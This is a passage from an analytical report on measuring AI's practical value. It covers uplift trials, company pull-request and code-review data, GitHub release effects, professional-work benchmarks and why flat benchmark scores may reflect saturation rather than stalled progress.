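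One way around the problem is to give everybody AI and vary which model they get. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing AI model extra training). The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

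This design removes the main weaknesses of the earlier trials. Participants don't have to give up AI and can't hold back the tasks where it helps most, and the script's final running time measures how well each person did. The design also comes close to a proper test of predictive validity, because researchers could repeat it with several models to check whether benchmark scores predict how much each model helps people.

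However, this result is much narrower than "AI makes researchers 1.8 times as fast". It compares two models with each other, not with working without AI. It covers one task with a clear numerical target, and agents tend to do well when they can measure their own progress. Only active human time counted toward the eight hours, so an agent could run for hours without using any of them.

A speed-up in reaching a given result can also exaggerate the difference in final results. If people make most of their progress early, the better group may reach the other group's final result in half the time and then improve on it only slightly. The time saved would matter to a firm that wants an adequate script soon, but a firm that wants a script that runs as fast as possible would care about the final difference.

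Even a reliable speed-up on coding does not transfer directly to a whole job. A model that METR (2026) published in July shows how the two are related. Let *β* be the share of time that a researcher spent on coding before AI, *g* the speed-up in coding, and *σ* a measure of how easily extra code can replace other work. If researchers divide their time in the best way both before and after, the speed-up in their overall output is

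*U* = [*β* *g*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it five times as fast. If extra code cannot replace any other work (*σ* = 0), the overall speed-up is 1.67. If extra code can easily replace other work (*σ* = 2), the researcher can run many more experiments instead of thinking hard about which to choose, and the overall speed-up is 3. METR doesn't know which value is right for AI research. With a coding speed-up of 1.8 instead of five, the overall speed-up ranges only from 1.29 to 1.40.

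### A company that doubled its pull requests

Trials like these follow individuals, but a company also has to review and combine what its developers write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affected a mid-sized software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

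The company reached its goal after ten months. Developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Reviewers merged 91% of them at first and 85% by the end.

To estimate AI's part in this, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared that with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They estimated an increase of about 1.5 times. The rest of the rise came in early 2026 and affected everybody at once, so the comparison can't show whether AI caused it. Better models or automated review could have helped the whole company, but so could changes unrelated to AI. If the comparison is sound, the true effect of AI is therefore between 1.5 and 2.09 times. That is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt AI and other statistical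 methods gave smaller estimates.

Developers' output rose only about 12% immediately after they started using AI, and the rest of the gain came with heavier use. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Some of the link between use and output probably exists because productive developers use the tools more.

The increase in pull requests doesn't seem to come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces, which can happen when a company rewards pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase. But AI can write more lines than a job needs, so none of these checks measures how much the additional code was worth.

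Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. This fits with METR's early trial, in which AI slowed experts working on mature projects. Most SWE-bench tasks also come from old, established projects, so SWE-bench scores may be less informative about new code, where the company's developers gained the most.

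### Who checked the extra code

The company's 85% merge rate measures something different from METR's maintainer study, whose results look far worse. Developers at the company could correct or discard an agent's work before anyone else saw it, most of the models were newer, and the review process had also changed.

Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment.

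These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew, to 3.1 times its starting level. The share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, so the number with none rose about ninefold. The number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds.

The company therefore met its goal partly by giving each change less human attention. That may have been sensible, since the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain, and such problems could appear after the study ended.

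The agents' ability to write code was not the main constraint at this company. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others of the same size to get from the first human review to merging, but they didn't need more rounds of revision, which is consistent with changes waiting for busy reviewers. More capable agents would make the queue longer unless they also reduced the checking each change needs. The tools were cheap by comparison, with spending on Claude Code reaching $856 per developer in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request.

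The company is close to a best case because it had generous budgets, plenty of new code and managers who wanted the project to succeed. A firm with older software and stricter review would probably benefit less.

### From code to releases

Merged code is only part of a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of it reaches users by measuring output at several stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The smallest unit counted is a changed line of code. Developers group related changes into commits, submit commits in pull requests, and eventually package a project into a release, a numbered version for people to use.

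The researchers compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. They looked separately at autocomplete, agents a developer supervises as the agents work, and agents that work alone and return a finished pull request. The table shows the increase each kind of tool added, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
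|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

The columns add up to the paper's main results: about 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. People might be most active when they try a new tool, which would inflate these numbers. To check for this, the researchers ran the same analysis on two non-AI tools. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and the packaging tool Docker raised them by 23%, far less than the agents did.

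The fall from 180% to 30% is somewhat exaggerated, partly because the 180% includes commits by autonomous agents, whose effect on releases the researchers could not measure. Without autonomous agents, the fall is from about 145% to 30%.

The percentages are also averages across developers, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 50 to 100. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. Weighting each quarter by its usual number of commits gives an overall rise of about 70%, not 109%. The estimate for releases covers only the minority of developers who had made a release shortly before adopting the tool. These developers were probably busier than average, so their commits probably rose by less than 109% too.

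Releases also vary in size. A project that publishes a new version every month may keep that schedule when its developers write twice as many fixes, and put more in each version. Counting releases would miss that improvement. The increase in useful software could therefore be well above 30%, although these objections can't account for the entire drop from commits to releases.

### Why more code adds so little

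Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing or deciding what to build. If the earlier output grows by a factor *A* and the human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by a factor

*G* = [*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* is the weight of the earlier output, and *σ* again measures how easily that output can replace human effort. Values of *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25 best fit the autocomplete results. With *σ* that low, extra code is of little use without extra review.

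Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Putting that into the formula gives a 55% rise in files changed, and applying the formula four more times gives a 9% rise in releases, close to the 10% in the table. An unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9.4%, so autocomplete had already brought almost all the benefit that writing code faster could bring. If people also got 25% more done at every later stage, releases would rise by 36%.

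These calculations are not forecasts. The researchers call their model highly stylised, and they fitted two of its numbers to the effects of a tool from 2022. The formula also assumes that developers who save time on writing code don't spend it on reviewing, whereas in METR's model, researchers can move their time to wherever it helps most.

Supervised agents have already done better than the formula predicts. They raised the numbers of files, commits and pull requests by considerably more than their extra lines of code would suggest, presumably because they also help organise and explain changes. Code review now holds back the other stages, so an agent that could review reliably might do more for the final product than one that scores much higher on a benchmark that tests only writing patches.

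### Do better models produce more?

If benchmark scores predict practical value, developers' output should rise when they get a better model. Demirer and colleagues looked for this rise among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The increase in these users' commits shrank and levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, then grew sharply after Opus 4.5 was released. Early users of GitHub's autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change during the study period, showed no similar growth. The researchers conclude that better models drove most of the later gain.

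He and colleagues found no additional gain for AI users over non-users after any of three model releases, including Opus 4.5. They did find that output rose with how much a developer had already used AI. Their estimates are imprecise because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release. The estimates would also miss any improvement that reached the whole company at once.

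Neither study separates the effect of better models from the effect of practice very well. Everybody in the Claude Code group started at the same time, so they already had months of experience when Opus 4.5 came out. The model is the likelier explanation for the sudden jump, because practice would normally have a more gradual effect. Random assignment, as in METR's pilot, separates the two much better, and the pilot's result suggests that a better model can save a lot of time on at least one task.

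### Products that few people use

Demirer and colleagues tracked the release and use of new applications in the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software. From mid-2025, the number of new applications rose sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, rose more mildly on Google Play, and changed little on SourceForge. But total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share failed to attract even a modest audience.

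The agents may be partly responsible for the flat usage if the additional applications are poor. But people also have limited time to spend on their phones, and even a good application can take a long time to attract users. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart. More capable agents might improve the applications, but they would not give people more time to use them, so flat usage is weak evidence about whether the agents are improving.

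App stores also leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves. A tool that saves ten accountants an hour a day is a success with only ten users. A better measure for such software is the result the company cares about, such as how long it takes to close the accounts each month.

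## Benchmarks built from paid and everyday work

Field studies show whether agents help people at work, but they take months and cover few models. Several groups have instead built benchmarks from work that professionals had already done, so they can repeat the test whenever a new model comes out. In autumn 2025 the best score was 47.6% on one of these benchmarks and 2.5% on another, so at most one of these scores can be a good estimate of how much professional work agents could do.

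### How each test decides that work is good enough

The *Remote Labor Index* is a set of 240 freelance projects, such as an animated advertisement or a floor plan with pictures of the finished rooms. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of the projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer started with and the work they delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

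An agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, to a standard a reasonable client would accept. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet the items on a list and still fall short of professional standards.

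OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is based on jobs instead of freelance projects. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, which would take an expert about seven hours each on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which, although style sometimes revealed the model's. The graders rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the human expert's or better, the highest share of any model tested. That result is more than a year old, and current models would probably do much better.

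Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, wanted a test that needs no human graders. More than 250 professionals contributed finished projects, many of which had taken days or weeks, and the team turned these into 1,490 tasks across 55 fields. Programs mark most of the results by comparing them with the professional's own. An agent passes a task only if it gets full marks. In mid-2026 the best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, passed 24.0% of the public tasks. No agent passed more than one of the 38 tasks in the hardest tier (2.6%). The researchers filled that tier with the hardest work they had, so its pass rate shows how much room the benchmark has left, not how agents do on typical professional work.

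### From six projects to 99

In October 2025 the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, Manus, reached the standard on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. With 240 projects, the margin of error on Fable 5.2's score is about six points, so chance doesn't explain its lead or the rise since 2025.

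Some of the rise came from a more generous test setup. The original tests had a limit of $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that three models tested in July 2026 each had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. A separate agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

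Fable 5 scored 15.8% in this setup, compared with a previous best of 4.2%. The Center published no scores for older models under the new conditions, so its results can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the setup. Opus 4.8 scored only 8.3% with the same tools and a smaller budget, which suggests that the model mattered a good deal. The newer setup is also more realistic for a firm deciding whether to use an agent, because the firm would presumably give the agent the programs it needs.

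A budget of $150 per project is large when the median project price is $200. If Fable 5 had spent the full budget on every project, each accepted result would have cost about $950, while the freelancers charged roughly $600 on average. The actual cost was lower because the Center set the limit high enough for most projects to finish within it, but someone would also have had to find the 38 accepted results among the 240. At a 41.3% success rate, spending the full budget on every project would cost about $360 per accepted result.

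The automation rate also gives a $50 job the same weight as a $5,000 one. The freelancers had charged $1,720 in total for the six projects that Manus completed, or 1.2% of the value of the whole set. Measured in dollars, the best result in 2025 was therefore half the headline figure.

### Who can judge the work

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the agent's work. The researchers adjusted it until its overall pass rate on four older models matched the human rate of 3.3%. When they then tried it on two newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%.

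For example, GPT-5.5 was asked to redesign a bathroom and deliver realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice, and current agents are weak at operating such programs.

The AI judge still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it is useful for comparing them. But its scores implied that agents could do two or three times as much of this work as they actually could. The error appeared only with the newer models, so a chart of the judge's scores would have made progress look much faster than it was.

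Human judgments are also less certain than a high agreement rate suggests. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. But two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject almost everything. The researchers expect agreement to fall as agents' work gets more complex, and at a 41.3% pass rate there are many more projects that reasonable people could disagree about. On GDPval, where the work was closer in quality, human experts agreed on 71% of comparisons.

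### Why the scores are so far apart

| Benchmark | Human time per task | What counts as success | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours on average | Work as good as an expert's, or better | Experts who don't know whose work is whose |
| Remote Labor Index | 28.9 hours on average | Work that a client would accept and that is as good as the freelancer's | Three evaluators who know which work is the freelancer's |
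| Agents' Last Exam | Hours to weeks | Full marks | Mostly programs |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare agents with professionals and count a tie as a success. On this scale, a typical professional would score somewhat above 50%, not 100%, because a professional would sometimes do worse than an equally good peer. A GDPval score of 47.6% was therefore already close to the human level, even though it looks low.

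The two tests use the human work differently, however. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index take the freelancer's work as the reference and look for ways the agent's falls short. GDPval's graders choose the better of two unlabelled pieces of work, so the expert can lose for a dull layout or a careless mistake. Remote Labor Index evaluators also know which work is human, which may make them harsher on the agent, though nobody has measured by how much.

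The kind of work probably matters more. Many Remote Labor Index projects involve 3D models, video or architectural drawings, and the agents of 2025 were bad at these. Evaluators judged 46% of the deliveries to be of poor quality and 36% incomplete, and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. One typical failure was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The same agents matched the freelancers on some sound editing, logos, written reports and interactive charts. Agents could write the code for a chart and check that it ran, but they often could not tell whether two views of a building were consistent.

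Task length doesn't seem to explain the difference in results, although the average freelance project took four times as long as the average GDPval task. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancer, agents did no worse on the longer ones. Agents failed at some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a professional hours. Each model had at most 38 successes, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect of length. Even so, the result is a good reason not to apply time horizons, which METR measured mostly on software tasks, to freelance work in general.

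Strict marking explains much of the low pass rate on Agents' Last Exam. On the easiest tier, Codex with GPT-5.5 earned 64.7% of the available marks but got full marks on only 38.1% of the tasks. Many tasks also give a score of zero if the agent fails a required condition. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if they would make the tool collide with something, however accurate the rest of the part is. ShellBench has a similar rule for everyday requests. The pass rate is the better guide for a firm that would send the work straight to a customer, while the share of marks may better reflect the value of a draft that an employee will finish.

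The tasks are also hard when they need no graphical programs. The same agent scored 82% on Terminal-Bench but only 23.3% on these tasks in Agents' Last Exam, so trouble with mouse and screen can't be the main cause of the difficulty. Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of another agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and found that in about three-quarters of them it had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach. They conclude that it lacked knowledge of the field more than the ability to carry out the steps. It often wrote an improvised script where a professional would have used specialised software.

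The models also rank differently on different tests. Fable 5 scored two and a half times as high as GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.0% of the tasks in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% in Codex at about a quarter of the cost. Chance could easily explain the two-point difference, but not Fable 5's lead on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. Fable 5 had three times GPT-5.5's budget on those projects, which may have helped, and they depend more on how the work looks. A design studio and an engineering firm could reasonably choose different models on this evidence.

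### Work that the tests leave out

A fair and repeatable test needs tasks that an agent can do alone from written instructions, with a result that someone can judge soon afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues therefore excluded projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months to see the effect, as when improving a website's search ranking. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or communication between people. They also put the full context of each task in the instructions, and found that models did worse when given less context. Expert graders rated 89% of the 220 public tasks as well specified, according to *DAYJOB* (2026), which introduces a similar test for healthcare and finance. The requests employees get from their managers are usually less well specified.

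The need for automatic marking rules out still more tasks. Sun and colleagues would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters" because no program can check whether the game is any good. They would accept a task to rebuild an existing game in a particular program, since they can compare the copy with the original. Their benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can reach a result that a professional has already chosen, but leaves out choosing the result, which is the harder part of many jobs.

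These restrictions probably make the scores overestimate how well an agent would do on whole jobs. But the agent also can't ask questions or respond to comments during the tests, as a freelancer normally would, and this could make the scores too low. Which effect is larger depends on the job.

The choice of occupations is a separate problem. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues examined 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026). They had a language model match a sample of about 10,000 tasks to the jobs and skills in O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. When people checked some of the matches, agreement was about 90%.

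Most of the tasks belonged to computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of US workers. Other fields got very little attention even though much of their work happens on computers:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks covered skills just as unevenly. Their tasks mostly call for finding information and working with computers. When skills are weighted by how much they matter in each job, these two account for less than 5% of US employment. Dealing with other people matters in most jobs, but hardly any benchmark tests it. Wang and colleagues think benchmark designers have favoured work that is easy to describe and check over work that employs many people or produces a lot of value.

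GDPval covered 47.8% of the fields of work in the catalogue, the most of any of the 43 benchmarks, while SWE-bench covered 13.0%. The Remote Labor Index covered 21.7%, but Wang and colleagues could examine only nine of its public projects, so the full set probably covers more. Agents' Last Exam came out later and was designed to cover all 55 of its fields.

This kind of coverage means only that a benchmark has at least one task in a field. GDPval has five public tasks per occupation, so each task is worth 20 points of an occupation's score. Agents' Last Exam has about three public tasks per field. An accountant can't learn much from either about how well agents do accounting. Narrower benchmarks are more useful for judging performance in one field. *APEX-Agents* (2026), for example, has 480 tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, who estimated that each would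 take an experienced professional one to two hours.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose a benchmark's fields by their share of GDP or from O\*NET, because AI's effects are very uneven and many tasks are not worth the price of a leading model. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. It deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

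That is a sensible way to compare expensive models for the people most likely to pay for them. But it can't show how much of the economy agents could affect, because the designers chose in advance where to look for effects. A government that wants to know which workers might lose their jobs needs the broader kind of test, with many more tasks per occupation than have been published for any of these benchmarks.

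### The same ranking at a different level

In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 240 tasks. They built 94 of these from real records, such as aviation accident reports and clinical cases, and adapted the other 146 from existing benchmarks. Building tasks from real records takes a lot of effort, and comparing results on the two sets can show what difference it makes.

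In each task, the model joins a small team in which one member is scripted to cause trouble, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding a fact the team needs. Code checks the final result. The researchers scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone when given all the information, so that a low score would reflect poor teamwork rather than a lack of knowledge.

The two kinds of task ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but average scores on them differed by 10.7 points. Changing the harness likewise shifted scores but preserved the ranking. Either set of tasks can therefore be used to choose the better model, but the two give different estimates of how often a model will succeed.

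Neither answer is the right one for a particular workplace. Real accident reports aren't a random sample of the problems a hospital or airline will have next year. Colleagues also affect how hard the work is. Every model passed most tasks when the scripted teammate behaved well, but scores fell by 20 to 47 points when the teammate caused trouble. An agent in an office with few conflicts could therefore do far better than its benchmark score.

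The agreement on ranking also has limits. The models' overall scores ranged from about 19 to 77 out of 100, and with that much spread, predicting a model's score on one set from its score on the other would still typically miss by about two points. That is more than the gap between the top two models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, which were less than a point apart. Both sets also used the same scripted teammates and scoring method. The correlation therefore shows that the source of the material made little difference to the ranking within this test, but not that the ranking would hold in a real team.

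A firm may also need one aspect of teamwork more than the others. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same overall score, but Gemini passed 98% of the tests in which it had to take over and repair a weaker model's work, against 84% for GPT-6 Astra. When a senior colleague got absorbed in a minor problem as a deadline approached, GPT-6 Astra brought the team back on track 94% of the time, against 67% for Gemini. Gemini would better suit a job checking other people's work, and GPT-6 Astra a job running projects.

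Epoch AI came closer to forecasting how agents would perform in one workplace by testing them on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the group gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The agents had to gather the context themselves, and staff judged the results as they would a colleague's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. No model met the standard for an employee, and none did in Hong's later test of newer models. Eleven tasks are far too few to support broad conclusions about research organisations, but the results are more relevant to Epoch's own decisions than a score from 240 freelance projects.

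## When a flat score means stalled progress and when it does not

When evaluators give the same test to every new model, people judge the pace of AI progress by how quickly the scores rise. If the scores flatten, the chart looks the same whether agents have stopped improving or the benchmark is saturated, meaning that the top scores are so close to the ceiling that the test no longer separates better agents from worse ones.

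### How steady gains produce a flat line

Suppose every task in a benchmark is equally difficult, and an agent's chance of solving one follows a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that METR also uses for time horizons. The score is then

score = *c* × σ(*a* − *d*)

where *a* is the agent's ability, *d* is the difficulty of the tasks and *c* is the benchmark's ceiling. Each one-unit step in *a* multiplies the odds of success on a sound task by about 2.7. The table follows an agent that starts with *a* equal to *d* and gains one step with each new version.

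| Version | Score with a ceiling of 100% | Score with a ceiling of 83.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 42% |
| 2 | 73% | 61% |
| 3 | 88% | 74% |
| 4 | 95% | 80% |
| 5 | 98% | 82% |

The agent improves by the same amount at each step, but with a perfect benchmark the first step adds 23 points and the last adds three. The right-hand column uses the rough ceiling that OpenAI's audit implies for SWE-bench Verified. In that column, the second-to-last step adds about six points and the last adds two or three, so on a chart of the scores, progress would appear to be stopping.

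The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which is close to the move from version 3 to version 4 in that column. With the exact scores, the formula gives a gain of 1.25 steps if the ceiling is 83.6%, 0.6 steps if it is 89.8%, which allows for passes on faulty tasks, and 0.35 steps if it is 100%.

None of these figures estimates how much agents improved, because real tasks vary in difficulty, agents passed some of them from memory, and the logistic curve may not fit. But the same six-point gain can mean fast or slow progress, depending on the benchmark's ceiling, which OpenAI could only locate to within several points in its audit.

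Lenient tests flatten the line too, because an agent gains nothing by properly solving tasks for which it already gets credit.

### Progress that starts below the floor

A score can also stay flat at the bottom of the scale. Under the same formula, with a ceiling of 100%, an agent five steps below the difficulty of the tasks scores 0.7%, and one eight steps below scores 0.03%. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, both would typically solve one task or none, even though the first is three steps better.

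Long tasks with strict grading are especially prone to this. Suppose a task has twenty steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right half the time almost never succeeds. Raising its per-step reliability to 80% is a large improvement, but it lifts the success rate only to about 1%. At 95% per step the success rate is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. The pass rate therefore stays near zero through much of the agent's improvement and then rises quickly.

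ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments without explaining the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% in the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% in that setup and 100% in the one adapted for OpenAI's models.

If the logistic curve applies, going from 1% to 79% takes about six steps, and the March models may have started well below 1%. No one could tell from their scores whether they were one step or five from visible progress. A reader in March could fairly have concluded that models were bad at the test, but not that they would stay bad for long.

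In the adapted setup, scores on the benchmark rose from the floor to 100% in eight months. A score of 100% doesn't show the limit of a model's ability, and a better model could only match it. The standard setup still leaves room to compare the leading models.

### Points are not equal units

These examples assume that ability comes in steps of a fixed size. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available measure of AI has such steps. A scale that does is called an interval scale. Celsius is one, because a rise of one degree is the same rise in temperature wherever it starts. Claims that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down need an interval scale of capability. Benchmark percentages don't provide one, because equal gains in score need not be equal gains in capability.

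Lewis compares benchmarks with exams. If one person gets six out of ten in a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would say 50% better. For a benchmark score to be meaningful, it has to reflect the skill the test is meant to measure, and that skill has to match what people care about. Both matches can be approximate if the claim is only that one agent is better than another, but they have to be nearly exact to support a claim about how much better.

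The value of an extra benchmark point also depends on the job. For software that steers an aircraft, nearly all the value may come from removing the last fraction of a percent of errors. For a system that makes scientific discoveries, even a low success rate could be transformative, and raising it further would matter less.

This argument weakens the optimists' case as much as the sceptics'. An upward bend in benchmark scores is no better evidence that progress is accelerating than a flattening curve is that progress has stalled.

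Some claims of stagnation are meaningful even when a benchmark's units are unequal. The claim that progress has slowed requires equal units because it compares the sizes of two gains, but the claim that progress has stopped requires only the order of the scores. Changing the units can make steady gains look uneven, but it can't create or erase a gain if the agents stay in the same order. So if no new agent beats the old ones on a test where scores have room to rise or fall, the best score is flat on any scale that preserves that order.

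### Do time horizons or composite indexes solve the problem?

METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Lewis points out that treating each hour as an equal amount of capability leads to the odd conclusion that the step between those two models was bigger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

METR instead treats each doubling as an equal step, which makes Opus 4.6 about 1.3 doublings better. This has some support, because Fithian found that outside the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for the AI rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. The best current agents have horizons of many hours, outside that stretch, so doublings are a reasonable unit of task difficulty for them. But Fithian's measure of difficulty comes from a statistical model, and each doubling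 need not bring the same practical benefit.

The human completion times could also distort the estimated pace of progress. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than an average professional would need, so the horizons for recent models would be too low and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

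The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on each benchmark is

score = σ( *α* (*C* − *D*) )

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* sets how sharply the benchmark separates models. It then finds the values that best fit all the scores together. On a benchmark with *α* equal to 1, a model that scores 88% is three units more capable than one that scores 27%.

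This removes some problems, since a model near the ceiling of an old benchmark can earn a higher index on a newer one. But those three units come from the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. Lewis thinks the exact curve matters fairly little, because other plausible curves would give much the same overall picture. The bigger worry is that designers choose tasks that separate the current leading models. If newer benchmarks cover a narrower or wider range of ability than older ones, then without the shared-curve assumption, the index may not distinguish a change in the models from a change in the tests.

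Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a test of writing code under tight limits. The researchers fitted eight types of curve to the data available at successive dates and checked how well each predicted the following six months. On three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

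WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused recent training on that kind of work. The researchers also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so they could have missed a change.

The one-off jump is the safest of these findings, because it requires only that reasoning models outscored other models of about the same date. The twofold to threefold difference in pace is more vulnerable to Lewis's objection, because reasoning models are mostly in the upper part of each scale, where a unit might represent a smaller gain. The agreement between the ECI and time horizons also confirms less than it seems to, since the way people choose tests could distort both in the same way.

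A chart of record scores may seem to show faster progress if a company releases ten small upgrades instead of one large one. To check for this effect, Epoch AI repeated its analysis with values interpolated for each day between releases, and its main conclusions held.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.) METR measured this pace on the ECI, so "twice as fast" means twice as many index points per month, which may or may not mean twice as much useful progress.

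### A security start-up in March 2025

In March 2025 the founder of a small security company argued that AI models had hardly improved since the previous August, whatever their benchmark scores. The company used models to search large codebases for security flaws. Switching from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had improved its product so much that its internal benchmark began to saturate. Two later versions of Sonnet brought a small gain and then a smaller one. No other new model, including OpenAI's reasoning models, made a significant difference to the benchmark or to the developers' success in finding new bugs. Founders in other industries had described similar experiences.

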